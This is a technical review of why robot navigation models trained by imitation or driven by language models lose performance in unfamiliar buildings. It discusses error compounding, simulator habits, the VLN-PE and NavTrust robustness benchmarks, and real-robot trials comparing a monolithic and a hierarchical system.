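Imperfect demonstrations also make plain imitation harder. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which the expert takes a random action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner has to match the expert without these slips. The number of demonstrations the learner needs grows with the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Over 50 steps, this factor is about 14 for 5% noise and about 240 for 10%. If the learner receives corrections in the states it visits, the number grows only polynomially with $T$. A planner in a simulator makes no such slips, but a person steering a robot by joystick does. The experiments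 covered arithmetic and mathematics problems, so the size of the effect in navigation is unknown.

How fast errors grow also depends on the kind of command. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) write that errors grow at most polynomially with the length of the run when actions are discrete. For continuous actions, such as speeds, they constructed worst-case tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially, even though the system is stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance fades with time. An error that grew by 10% per step would be 117 times as large after 50 steps. A model that outputs "forward 25 cm" or "turn left 15°" falls under the discrete case, whereas one that outputs speeds or waypoints may be subject to exponential growth.

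According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025), two common practices avoid the exponential growth of errors. If the system is stable without the model, carrying out several commands in a row before consulting the model again is enough. A low-level controller that tracks a target position can provide this stability, but on a mobile robot it needs a reliable estimate of the robot's position. If the system is not stable, developers can add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the data include examples of the expert returning to its route.

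A drawback of carrying out several commands in a row is that the model doesn't use new pictures in the meantime. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual justification, that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. A robot that works this way around people needs another component that responds faster.

Demonstrations can also be varied enough to make corrections unnecessary. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) expresses this as a limit on a ratio:

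$$\frac{d^{\pi}(x)}{d^{\pi_E}(x)} \le C_\infty$$

The numerator is how often the learner visits state $x$, and the denominator is how often the expert does. If the ratio stays below a fixed number for every state and every policy the training could produce, demonstrations alone can be enough. Shortest-path demonstrations are a poor fit for this condition, because the expert never goes behind the sofa and the ratio there is infinite.

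All of these results assume that the learner works in the same environment as the expert who trained it. In a new building, this assumption is false from the first step.

### What corrections have achieved in practice

The clearest experiment on the value of corrections used a robot arm. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compared two versions of a system, each given 26,373 labelled examples and the same amount of training. The version that learned only from the expert's runs succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes, while the version trained with DAgger, which learned from states the learner had visited, succeeded in 87.8%. With 111,555 examples, the expert-only version still reached only 78.8%, compared with 90.7% for DAgger.

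The evidence is weaker in navigation. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) reports that standard DAgger raised success on the unseen houses of R2R-CE only from 57.0% to 57.1%. The paper attributes this to a conflict within the training examples. The expert's correction at a wrong position may be right, but it doesn't match the images that led there, so a model that takes this history as input may learn inconsistent behavior. The paper's own method returns the robot to an earlier point on the correct route and trains it from there. It reached 57.6%, but the gain is too small to confirm the explanation.

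Developers use DAgger anyway. *StreamVLN* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter video-language model trained first on demonstrations and then on corrected runs of its own. The model reached 56.9% on the same houses. A common complaint is that DAgger takes too many resources. *DA-Nav* (2026) notes that it needs a simulator running during training, which is hard to scale to large vision-language models, and *ReflectVLN* (2026) criticizes the resources needed for repeated sampling.

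DAgger also collects the learner's mistakes only in the training buildings. It addresses the shift that the model's own actions cause, but not the other shifts. *IndustryNav* (2025), a simulated warehouse benchmark, includes a policy trained with DAgger to copy the A* path planner, and warns that training on a limited set of warehouse layouts may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

### Habits from simulator demonstrations

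A fine-tuned model can copy its expert perfectly and still drive badly in a real building, because the expert's habits suit the simulator.

One such habit is cutting corners. The shortest path around an obstacle passes as close to its corner as the planner's safety margin allows. The virtual robot in R2R-CE is 20 cm across, so a planner with no added margin can route its centre 10 cm from a door frame. A delivery robot 50 cm across needs 25 cm, so it would hit the frame if it followed the same path. A trained model doesn't reproduce routes to the centimetre, but nothing in the examples favours leaving more room.

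DAgger doesn't remove this behavior. In DifNav's training, the program that corrects the robot picks the action that brings it closest to the expert's route. If that route runs close to a wall, the corrections steer the robot close to the wall too.

Training with a virtual robot of only one size causes a related problem. If every training example comes from a robot 20 cm across, the model cannot learn that a wider robot should not enter some gaps the smaller one fits through. Training on robots of several sizes can help if the model also receives the size as an input. In a hierarchical system, the developer can enter the real width in the planner.

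R2R-CE lets the simulated robot slide along walls, which makes some wrong commands look right. Suppose the model commands a 25 cm step into a wall at an angle of 20°. If the simulator keeps the movement parallel to the wall, the robot advances about 23 cm. A real robot would scrape its side or stall, but trial-and-error training in the simulator credits the step with nearly as much progress as a correct one.

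DifNav's results show how much contact a successful run can include. It isn't a language model but a smaller trained network, and its developers trained and tested it in the same three scenes, so the figures are for familiar places. They also varied how much of the history the network received:

| Observations given to the network | Success rate | Collisions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Current one only | 49.5% | 7.1 |
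| Three latest | 91.4% | 8.7 |
| Five latest | 74.3% | 9.2 |
| Every fourth point of the history | 89.2% | 19.8 |

The best version succeeded in 91.4% of runs but collided 8.7 times per run over an average path of 9.8 m, or almost once per metre. A simulator may count one long scrape as several collisions, but no hospital would accept a robot that did either.

The table also shows that success fell by 17 percentage points when the history grew from three observations to five. The paper suggests that longer histories dilute the network's attention and may include misleading stretches in which the robot was stuck or turning on the spot. Such stretches are probably more common in an unfamiliar building, so a history length chosen for the training scenes may not work as well there.

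### Prompted models

A prompted model has no navigation training set to compare with a new building. Its general training data may include millions of pictures of corridors, but providers rarely publish that data. The nearest substitute is the set of scenes in which the developer tested the prompt. One error can still lead to another, because a wrong turn gives the robot a view that the developer's tests may not have included.

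The prompt can also cause wrong commands. Hafez and colleagues report that some wordings made their own planning fail, and they cite research in which small adversarial changes to prompts or sensor data reduced performance by 19–29%. Those changes were chosen to do harm, so the range isn't an estimate of the effect of a receptionist phrasing a request differently.

*From Prompts to Paths* (2025) gives a rough picture of how results vary across requests. It tested ten requests five times each, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with a simulated robot in a factory scene. "Go to the pile of pellet" worked well, but the nearly identical "Go to the pile of dark brown boxes" did not. "Make a 360-degree turn" also worked, while "Look around" failed, although the same movement could satisfy both. The second difference looks like an effect of wording, but the paper's discussion describes the turning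 task as driving to a visible object, so it's unclear what the robot actually had to do. The study didn't try one task in several wordings, which would have separated wording from difficulty. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model now, and a newer one might manage more of the requests.

Software can lose information when it converts range readings into text. *From Prompts to Paths* divides the laser scan into three sectors and describes the nearest obstacle in each by distance and angle. An open doorway whose frame is one metre away can get the same description as a solid wall at one metre, so the model can't find the doorway from the text and has to rely on the camera image. Hafez and colleagues instead listed the ranges separately, which keeps the doorway in the text, but the model has to read them in the right order. If it reads a right-to-left list as left-to-right, it will steer away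 from the gap.

Neither team compared two formats on the same scan, so their results can't show which is safer or how much performance is lost when the format changes. Developers face this question whenever they replace the laser scanner, since the new one may return a different number of readings or measure in millimetres.

The model's reply can also be faulty. *Plug-and-Play LLM Knowledge Extraction for Robot Navigation* used DistilGPT-2, a very small language model, to suggest a forward speed and turning rate in a fixed text format. Software checked that each reply was well formed, on time and within the speed limits. About 80% passed, and when a reply failed, the robot used its conventional controller's command instead. Larger models may well follow a format more reliably, but these checks can't detect a well-formed command that would steer the robot into a wall.

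With this arrangement, the model reduced the robot's average final position error from 24.6 cm to 15.9 cm in a 5 m by 5 m maze, with 60 trials per condition. But the model only adjusted speeds as the robot approached a traffic sign, and the conventional controller handled everything else.

Input length is another untested difference. If the software adds each picture and reply to the prompt, a 100 m route produces a much longer input than the 10 m route the developer tuned it on. DifNav's results suggest that more history can worsen navigation, but they come from a trained network given at most a handful of observations. *From Prompts to Paths* reports failures on tasks that needed several stages of exploration, and attributes them partly to the model's limited memory. It didn't vary input length, so the tasks themselves could equally be the cause.

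### The argument from broad pre-training

A developer might reply that this no longer matters much, because a large model has learned from so many pictures and so much text that no ordinary building is unfamiliar to it. StreamVLN, for instance, builds on a general video-language model, and its developers mixed general data into the later training.

The argument is a good one for objects, rooms and words. A broadly trained model can recognise a sofa in a colour and shape that no scanned house contains. It can use the fact that sinks are usually in kitchens and connect "the loo" with a door marked WC. This should considerably reduce the effect of the shifts in appearance and language, and help somewhat with layout.

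Recognising an object isn't enough to reach it. One request in *From Prompts to Paths* was to find an object for carrying some beers, in a scene with a plastic basket. Gemini did poorly, although general training should teach a model that baskets are used for carrying. The robot also had to search, because none of the targets was fully in view from where it started.

Broad pre-training also doesn't by itself teach a model how much clearance a particular robot needs, how far it travels while braking or how long it takes to respond, because images of other buildings don't contain these values. The gap a robot can pass through depends on its width. Its stopping distance depends on its load, its brakes and the floor, and its delay depends on the computer and network that run the model.

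The developer can write the robot's size and stopping distance into the prompt, for example that it is 60 cm wide and needs 40 cm to stop. The model still has to judge from a picture whether a gap is 55 cm or 65 cm wide, whereas a depth sensor measures the gap directly. Hafez and colleagues gave clearance and braking to a safety layer, and the DistilGPT-2 system left speed limits and slowing near obstacles to its conventional controller.

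Navigation training on many different robots prepares a model for unfamiliar conditions better than general pre-training does. Mistral's small trajectory network, for example, receives the robot's height and radius as inputs, so it can learn how clearance depends on size. This learning should hold for robots and obstacles like those in its training data. A trolley with a projecting shelf, or a ramp that doubles the braking distance, may be too different from that data, even if the model can name both correctly.

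## Losses measured one factor at a time in simulation

Two simulated benchmarks help show which change in conditions makes a language-guided robot fail. VLN-PE varies the robot's body, how it moves and the lighting. NavTrust corrupts the images, depth readings and instructions that a navigation system receives.

### Giving the virtual robot a body

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, moved the 90 Matterport3D houses from Habitat to a simulator built on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, which calculates forces, contacts and balance. The robots are a four-legged robot, a small wheeled robot and humanoids made by Unitree. The team repaired by hand the holes in some scanned floors where a leg could get stuck.

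The legged robots use controllers that turn a speed command into leg movements. Because these controllers couldn't climb stairs reliably, the team removed every route with stairs, which left 1,347 routes in unseen houses. The results therefore don't cover buildings where the robot has to use stairs.

VLN-PE adds two measures to the usual ones. The fall rate is the share of runs in which the robot leans more than 15° sideways or 35° forwards or backwards, or in which its body drops too close to its feet. The stuck rate is the share of runs in which it moves less than 0.2 m and turns less than 15° over 50 steps.

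The team tested five methods. NaVid is a fine-tuned video-language model with 7 billion parameters that works from ordinary camera images. VLMaps is a hierarchical system in which a language model breaks the instruction into subgoals and a path planner steers the robot to them. Seq2Seq, CMA and RDP are much smaller networks that also use a depth camera. These three aren't language models, but the team could retrain them. It couldn't retrain NaVid because the training code wasn't public.

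These are the results for the walking H1 humanoid in unseen houses:

| Method | Trained in | Success | Falls | Stuck | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Habitat | 15.0% | 13.9% | 3.8% | 8.3 m |
| CMA | Habitat | 16.0% | 15.1% | 4.3% | 6.6 m |
| NaVid | Habitat | 22.4% | 8.6% | 0.5% | 7.1 m |
| Seq2Seq | VLN-PE | 15.9% | 19.7% | 3.7% | 9.5 m |
| CMA | VLN-PE | 18.8% | 18.6% | 3.1% | 10.1 m |
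| RDP | VLN-PE | 22.0% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 11.8 m |
| CMA | Habitat, then VLN-PE | 23.3% | 18.6% | 4.8% | 8.6 m |
| VLMaps (200 routes only) | No navigation training | 20.0% | 23.0% | 0% | 15.7 m |

Every method succeeded in less than a quarter of its runs. A robot that chose random actions moved only 11 cm on average and still scored 3.0%, so the baseline for comparison is 3.0%.

According to the paper's summary, success falls by 34% in relative terms when existing models move from Habitat to VLN-PE, but its detailed results imply a larger drop. Success fell by 10 percentage points for Seq2Seq, 16 for CMA and 18 for NaVid. Adding these to the scores in the table gives Habitat success rates of about 25%, 32% and 40%, so the relative drops were between 40% and 50%.

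NaVid's low fall rate is also partly due to its covering less ground than RDP. It often turned on the spot near the goal for more than 25 steps before stopping. NaVid fell in 8.6% of runs and RDP in 18.8%, but the difference per 100 m was much smaller, at about 1.2 falls for NaVid and 1.6 for RDP. Wang, Xia and colleagues suggest another reason for the low rate, which is that a large model's general knowledge helps it to avoid obstacles.

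### How much of the loss comes from walking

Moving to VLN-PE changes both the images and the movement, so either or both could cause the overall drop. The platform's "flash" control separates the two by placing the robot directly at its target position, much as Habitat does, while keeping it in the VLN-PE houses.

The CMA model trained in Habitat scored about 32% there, 21.7% in VLN-PE with flash control, which moves the robot without physical steps, and 16.0% when the humanoid had to walk. Roughly 10 of the 16 points were therefore lost without walking, under conditions that differ from Habitat in camera height, rendering and lighting, among other things. The split is approximate because the 32% comes from a rounded figure.

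A second experiment trained CMA from scratch on two sets of data, one recorded with flash control and the other with a walking robot, and tested both versions with both kinds of movement:

| Movement in training | Success with flash control | Success when walking |
|---|---|---|
| Flash control | 21.3% | 13.5% |
| Walking | 15.9% | 18.8% |

Each version did better with the movement it was trained on. The first version scored 7.8 points lower when the robot walked, and training with a walking robot recovered 5.3 of those points. The same training reduced falls from 25.7% to 18.6% of runs. Recording training data on the robot's own controller can therefore improve performance even if the houses and instructions stay the same.

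Scores from the two settings aren't directly comparable. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* gives its VLN-PE results with flash control, so they don't include the losses caused by walking. *Ground Slow, Move Fast* (2025) tested a newer system, DualVLN, on the walking H1. Without training on VLN-PE data, DualVLN beat every method it was compared with, including those that had such training. The low scores in the first table therefore don't represent the best current models. *HumanoidVLN* (2026) tested DualVLN, StreamVLN and two other recent models on four simulated humanoids over 933 routes, with no extra training, and reports their fall rates.

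### Camera height

The cleanest test of camera height compared two versions of CMA trained in Habitat, one with the camera at the default 1.2 m and the other at the H1's 1.8 m. On the walking H1, the 1.2 m version succeeded in 10.3% of runs and the 1.8 m version in 13.6%.

The apparent gain of 3.3 points from camera height is small enough to need caution. InternRobotics' *VLN-PE*, the page where the developers published their trained models, lists slightly different results from the paper for the same methods. RDP has 25.2% on the page and 22.0% in the paper, a difference about as large as that gain.

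The loss was much larger on the four-legged robot, whose camera is about 0.5 m above the floor. CMA trained in Habitat succeeded in only 4.7% of runs. Training on the four-legged robot's own data raised this to 17.0%, so the low view was usable for navigation, but the model had never been trained on it.

Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the differences between robots mainly to camera height, but their wheeled robot doesn't fit this explanation. When they raised its camera to about 1.2 m, the default height in Habitat, CMA still scored only 11.0%, compared with 16.0% on the taller humanoid. The way a robot moves must matter too. Matching the camera height alone may not be enough, so a hospital that buys a low delivery robot should ask for results from that machine.

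### Low light

The team tested the same humanoid on the same routes and changed only the lighting. Bright ceiling panels represented daytime and dim ones represented night. In a third setting, the only light came from the robot itself.

| Method | Bright panels | Dim panels | Robot's own light |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid (camera only) | 22.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| CMA (camera and depth) | 18.8% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
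| RDP (camera and depth) | 22.0% | 22.3% | 22.8% |

NaVid's success rate fell by more than half in dim light, while those of the other two hardly changed. A lamp on the robot barely helped, perhaps because it lit the wall ahead and left the sides dark.

The team concludes that depth readings protect a system's performance in the dark. That is plausible, since a depth image doesn't depend on room lighting the way a color image does. But NaVid also differs from the other two systems in size, design and training, and only the other two had been trained in VLN-PE. Testing CMA without its depth input would have separated these explanations.

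### New scenes

The team then tested whether models trained on Matterport3D houses work in other kinds of scene. Of ten synthetic homes, three supplied 441 training routes and the other seven supplied 1,287 test routes. NaVid succeeded in 18.6% of the test runs without tuning. RDP, a far smaller model, reached 28.5% after tuning on the three training homes.

RDP was already ahead of NaVid before tuning, with a score of 26.2%, so its lead does not show that a little local data beats a large model. Tuning raised RDP's score by only 2.3 points but cut falls from 34.5% to 14.0% of runs. CMA's score gained more from tuning, rising from 15.3% to 22.5%.

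NaVid did worst in a photorealistic copy of a real laboratory. It travelled 1.4 m on average, mostly turned in circles and succeeded in 5.8% of runs, compared with 26.8% for RDP without tuning. The developers suspect that rendering errors a person would hardly notice disturbed its image processing. They didn't test this by adding the same errors to the other scenes. The tuned models scored higher still, but their training routes came from the same laboratory, so those scores don't apply to unseen buildings.

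### Corrupting the inputs

NavTrust, which Jiang and colleagues released in March 2026, alters the robot's inputs while leaving the robot and the building unchanged. It covers seven navigation systems: NaVid, Uni-NaVid and ETPNav, which follow route instructions, and VLFM, L3MVN, WMNav and PSL, which search for a named object, such as a chair.

The benchmark has eight image corruptions: motion blur, poor focus, lens flare, spatter on the lens, an object in front of the lens, a blacked-out image, and low light with and without sensor noise. Depth readings can have random noise, missing areas, false distances caused by reflections (multipath interference) or precision lost to rounding by the sensor. Changes to instructions include capital letters, missing words, different styles and deliberately misleading additions. A setting from 0 to 1 controls the severity of image and depth corruptions,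 and the main tests use 0.5.

Clean success rates differ between systems, so NavTrust reports a performance retention score:

$$\text{retention score} = \frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{r_1}{r_0} + \frac{r_2}{r_0} + \dots + \frac{r_K}{r_0}\right)$$

Here $r_0$ is the system's result, such as its success rate, with clean inputs, and $r_1$ to $r_K$ are its results under each of the $K$ corruptions. A score of 1 means the system lost no performance on average.

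L3MVN's results with corrupted depth readings provide an example. It succeeded in 50% of clean runs, 2% with random noise, 25% with missing areas, 34% with multipath interference and 51% with rounded values. Its score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{2}{50}+\frac{25}{50}+\frac{34}{50}+\frac{51}{50}\right) = \frac{0.04+0.50+0.68+1.02}{4} = 0.56 .$$

L3MVN was unaffected by one fault and nearly useless under another, so its overall score of 0.56 does not mean that it works about half as well under every fault. The separate results are more useful for choosing a robot, especially those for faults that are likely in the building.

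### Image faults

Poor focus, flare and spatter reduced success by only 6 or 7 points on average. With a blacked-out image, the three camera-only systems lost 22 to 27 points, while ETPNav, which also uses depth, lost 15 and L3MVN lost none. Low light with sensor noise hurt camera-only systems most, reducing success by about 29 points for NaVid on R2R and about 31 for PSL.

VLFM had the highest retention score for image faults, 0.94. On RxR, the multilingual benchmark, Uni-NaVid scored 0.64 and NaVid 0.62. Jiang and colleagues suggest that VLFM benefits from building its map from depth readings and using a broadly trained vision-language model only to judge what the images show. The scores aren't fully comparable, because VLFM searches for an object and can keep looking if it misses it, while the other two have to follow a route and may get lost if they miss a landmark.

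Low light isn't always the worst fault. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) tested HAMT, an older system, with five image corruptions on the original R2R test, which uses fixed viewpoints. Low light did the least damage and speckle noise the most. The ranking therefore depends on the system and on how strong each corruption is, so a developer can't use another system's results to choose the worst-case test.

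Damage to the earlier images in a model's input can also lower its success rate. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) blurred some of these stored images for a model called CorrectNav, whose success rate fell from 56.0% to 50.0% with half of them blurred and to 35.8% with 90% blurred. The reported percentages are all consistent with a sample of 134 routes, in which the first drop would be eight runs. The model seems to tolerate moderate damage to its stored images, but the sample is too small to establish how much.

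### Depth faults

Depth readings help a robot in the dark, but they can also fail. Random noise in the depth readings cut VLFM's success rate from 50% to 0%, even though it was the system most robust to image faults. L3MVN fell from 50% to 2%, while ETPNav lost only 3 points and WMNav only 6.

The map probably causes the collapse. VLFM and L3MVN use depth readings to mark which parts of the floor are free, so noise can fill open space with obstacles that don't exist. WMNav relies mainly on the camera image and gives depth readings less weight when they appear unreliable. Jiang and colleagues attribute WMNav's more direct routes under depth faults to this design, but they didn't test it with the weighting switched off.

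Rounded values did little harm to most systems, but ETPNav's success rate on R2R fell from 65% to 48%. Missing areas reduced its success rate on RxR from 56% to 37%. This fault is likely in an office with glass partitions.

### Changed instructions

The instruction tests put numbers on the concern that a nurse won't phrase requests like a benchmark. On RxR, capital letters changed success by no more than 2 points. Rewriting the instructions in another style cost much more:

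| Change to the instruction | NaVid | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the words hidden | −12 | −21 | −28 |
| Simple, friendly wording | −13 to −18 | −24 to −27 | −26 to −33 |
| Formal wording with rare synonyms | −22 to −26 | −31 to −36 | −37 to −40 |

All values are changes in percentage points. Formal wording reduced all three systems' performance more than hiding half the words did. ETPNav has a fixed vocabulary and replaces any word outside it with a single "unknown" marker, so using a rare synonym for a landmark can remove that landmark from the instruction. With every word hidden, all three systems did little better than chance, which confirms that they had been using the instructions.

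Changing the language of the instructions can reduce success even more. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 59% of runs with American English instructions but only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which was trained on instructions in these languages, succeeded in 54% to 60% of runs in each. For a building with multilingual staff, the languages in the training data may matter more than the size of the model.

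### What the remedies gained

*RobustNav* (2021), an earlier benchmark, added faults to both images and movement. It reported that training on altered images and letting a system adapt to its surroundings recovered only part of the lost performance.

Jiang and colleagues tested remedies for image and depth faults on ETPNav, using part of R2R. Corruption-aware training mixes damaged inputs with clean ones. In distillation, a "teacher" model that has already had this training guides a "student" as it learns from corrupted inputs. Adapters are small added layers that learn to correct the internal signals while the original network stays fixed. The retention scores for success were:

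| Remedy | Image faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption-aware training, new fault in each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Corruption-aware training, same fault for a whole run | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| The same, with more practice on the worst faults | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Same fault for a whole run, at higher severity | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without a remedy, the score for depth faults was 0.62. Adapters raised it by 0.27, distillation by 0.23 and corruption-aware training by between 0.05 and 0.13. Adapters failed for images, which NavTrust attributes to a poor match with ETPNav's image-processing network. A developer could combine depth adapters with corruption-aware training for images, but NavTrust reports no result for that combination.

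Results also vary widely by fault. When areas of depth data were missing, success was 51% if the fault had changed in each frame of training and 25% if it had lasted for a whole run. With random depth noise, the order reversed, with 33% for faults that changed each frame and 59% for those that lasted. A buyer who expects one particular fault has reason to check the results for it, because the remedy with the best average may do worse on that fault.

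The team had a language model rewrite each instruction in the style of RxR before the navigation system received it. A fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA 3.2 raised the retention score by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, with only a prompt, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20 for the same three systems. The fine-tuned model was better at removing misleading additions, while o3 was better at paraphrasing unusual styles. Rewriting happens once per run, so it adds little delay.

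None of these experiments tested the system on a type of fault left out of its training. The scores show that ETPNav can learn to handle faults its developers anticipated, which is useful when a building's problems are known, but not how it would handle steam on the lens if training covered only blur and spatter. *FlowDec* (2026) addresses this problem with a component that cleans up camera images before they reach the navigation model. It is meant to work without retraining that model or knowing the type of corruption in advance.

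VLN-PE offers another remedy, which is to train one model on data from several robots. CMA's success in unseen houses was:

| Robot | Habitat data | Its own data | Data from all three robots | All three robots and Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16.0% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 26.9% |
| Four-legged | 4.7% | 17.0% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| Wheeled | 11.0% | 12.0% | 15.8% | 20.0% |

Wang, Xia and colleagues show that a single model can serve all three robots, but much of the gain came from adding the Habitat data. Without it, data from the other robots added almost nothing for the humanoid and the four-legged robot. Adding the other robots' data to the Habitat data raised the humanoid's result from 23.3% to 26.9%. Every robot in the test also supplied training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would do on a fourth robot.

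### Checks on real robots

Jiang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with Uni-NaVid and ETPNav on a robot in a laboratory. With clean inputs, each reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed both under low light with noise and with a blacked-out image. ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps under those two conditions, and in 42 and 46 after corruption-aware training.

The pattern reversed for altered instructions. Uni-NaVid succeeded in 41 steps with hidden words and 55 with formal wording, whereas ETPNav failed in both cases. After a language model rewrote the formal instruction, Uni-NaVid needed 33 steps and ETPNav reached the goal in 49.

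Each system was vulnerable to the same faults here as in simulation. The team reports a step count or a failure for each condition, but no success rate over repeated runs, so these results can't confirm the size of any loss.

The VLN-PE team ran a similar check with a four-legged Unitree Go2 on 14 indoor routes. CMA succeeded on one route without VLN-PE training and on four with it. The three extra successes are encouraging but weak evidence. Larger trials on physical robots, including one in ten scenes, are a better test.

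### Using these figures for a real building

A retention score can make a weak system look good. In VLN-PE, RDP's success rate rose slightly in dim light, giving it a retention score just above 1, but it still failed in more than three quarters of its runs. A system whose success rate fell from 80% to 56% would have a retention score of only 0.70 but would succeed more than twice as often as RDP. The absolute success rate is therefore the better guide to whether a robot can do the job, though the retention score helps identify the cause of a loss.

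Simulated faults also differ from real ones. Random noise affects a whole depth image, whereas a glass door may remove exactly the part that contains the obstacle. A real camera may lengthen its exposure in the dark, which adds motion blur to a dim picture. NavTrust's severity of 0.5 and VLN-PE's lamp settings have no direct equivalents that a technician could measure in a corridor. If a system fails under a simulated fault, that is a good reason to test the fault in the building, but the test is still necessary if the system passes.

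Changing one factor at a time shows what causes a loss, but not how faults interact. Camera-only systems lost the most performance when NavTrust combined low light with noise, two problems that often occur together. A dark corridor with glass walls would be a more serious combination, because ETPNav can fall back on depth readings when the camera image is poor, but the glass may corrupt those readings too. Neither benchmark reports a test with camera and depth inputs damaged at once, so a test plan for such a building needs to include one.

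## Tests on real robots in unfamiliar buildings

Only a physical test can measure how often a robot succeeds when many of these changes occur at once. Physical runs are slow and can damage the robot, so many papers report only a few. Wang, Sheng and colleagues at Tongji University ran 200, in ten places the robot had no information about. The real-world success rates given earlier for a hierarchical and a monolithic system come from these runs.

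### The Tongji robot and its two systems

The team built a wheeled robot with a 3D laser scanner and a camera on a tripod, 1.5 m above the floor. An onboard computer handled mapping and motor control, while the navigation models ran on a remote server. The robot sent its pictures over Wi-Fi and the server returned the next command.

The monolithic system was JanusVLN, a fine-tuned vision-language model that works from a single color camera view. It outputs the same steps as in R2R-CE, and the robot carried out each one directly. The robot also had a laser scanner, but JanusVLN received no data from it.

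CLASH, the hierarchical system, uses a 360° camera. Software proposes several waypoints, and CLASH picks one with help from a general vision-language model of 72 billion parameters. The robot then drives there using its laser scanner and SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), which builds a map while working out the robot's position on it. CLASH also stores a graph of the places the robot has visited.

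CLASH needed more computing time per decision than JanusVLN but less in total, because it made far fewer decisions. These timings exclude network delay, which the team says could slow the robot substantially. Weak Wi-Fi, in a basement for example, would increase that delay.

Liuyi Wang is first author of both the survey and the CLASH paper, so the team was comparing its own system with another group's. That doesn't make the result wrong, but developers usually know best how to set up their own software.

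The ten scenes included laboratories, lounges, libraries, cafés, homes and a garden. The team wrote ten instructions for each scene, and every system attempted each instruction once from the same starting position. Of the 100 instructions, 70 gave step-by-step directions like those in R2R, 20 described what the speaker wanted, and 10 told the robot to go somewhere and come back. Any collision ended the run.

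### Results, and a stricter definition of success

Suppose the instruction is to stop once the robot is out of the door. A robot that stops just inside the door is within 3 m of the goal and counts as successful under the usual rule, although it never left the room. Wang, Sheng and colleagues therefore added a strict success rate:

$$\mathrm{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left[d(p_i, g_i) \le 3\text{ m}\right]\cdot \mathbb{I}\left[\mathrm{sem}_i = 1\right]$$

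Here $d(p_i, g_i)$ is the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal in run $i$. The value of $\mathrm{sem}_i$ is 1 if the final position fits the meaning of the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a run has to meet both conditions.

| | JanusVLN (monolithic) | CLASH (hierarchical) |
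|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 61% | 66% |
| Success on the robot | 22% | 51% |
| Strict success on the robot | 17% | 37% |
| Came within 3 m of the goal at any point | 27% | 67% |
| Runs with a collision | 51% | 7% |
| Success with step-by-step directions | 15 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Success when told what the speaker wanted | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Success on return trips | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

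Subtracting the other two kinds of instruction from the totals gives the step-by-step counts. The two systems lost performance for different reasons. CLASH succeeded in 63% of the runs with step-by-step directions, close to its 66% in simulation, where all the directions are of this kind. Most of its overall drop therefore came from the other 30 instructions. The routes differed from the benchmark's, so the match could be partly luck. JanusVLN succeeded in only 21% of the step-by-step runs, so unfamiliar kinds of instruction can't explain its drop from 61%.

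Collisions explain more of the gap between the two systems. They ended 51 of JanusVLN's runs, and it succeeded in 22 of the other 49, or 45%. CLASH succeeded in 51 of its 93 collision-free runs, or 55%. The gap is 10 percentage points in collision-free runs, compared with 29 points overall. This comparison probably makes JanusVLN look better than it is, because its collision-free runs are likely to have been the easier ones.

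Stopping was a bigger problem for CLASH than collisions. In 100 runs, it came within 3 m of the goal 67 times, stopped within that distance 51 times and stopped in the right place 37 times, so in 30 runs it got close but did not stop in the right place. For a task such as delivering a parcel to a particular desk, the 37% figure is the relevant one.

### Vague requests and return trips

In one of the 20 vaguer instructions, the speaker says they are tired and asks to go to the bed. CLASH succeeded with seven of the 20 and JanusVLN with five. Both systems often drove through the right area and continued until they reached the step limit. Wang, Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the wording, because many of these instructions contain no clear cue for when to stop, whereas R2R directions usually end with one.

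JanusVLN, the monolithic system, did better than CLASH only on return trips, completing two out of ten while CLASH completed none. A typical instruction sent the robot towards a refrigerator and then back to the living room. A difference of two runs could easily be chance, but CLASH's zero is still surprising because its team credits its graph of visited places with letting it return to earlier positions. However, a graph can't help if the model doesn't recognize that the robot has arrived.

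Delivery robots make return trips routinely, so this failure matters in practice. A developer could avoid some of these failures by saving the starting point as a map position and handling the return as a separate command. The language model would then only have to recognize the outward destination.

### Why the robots hit things

JanusVLN's collisions were often with obstacles that had already been in view. As the robot approached, the obstacle left the camera's view. The model has no lasting record of where obstacles are, so it treated the space ahead as free and commanded another step forward. Training on simulated shortest paths had also taught the model to cut corners, which made the problem worse.

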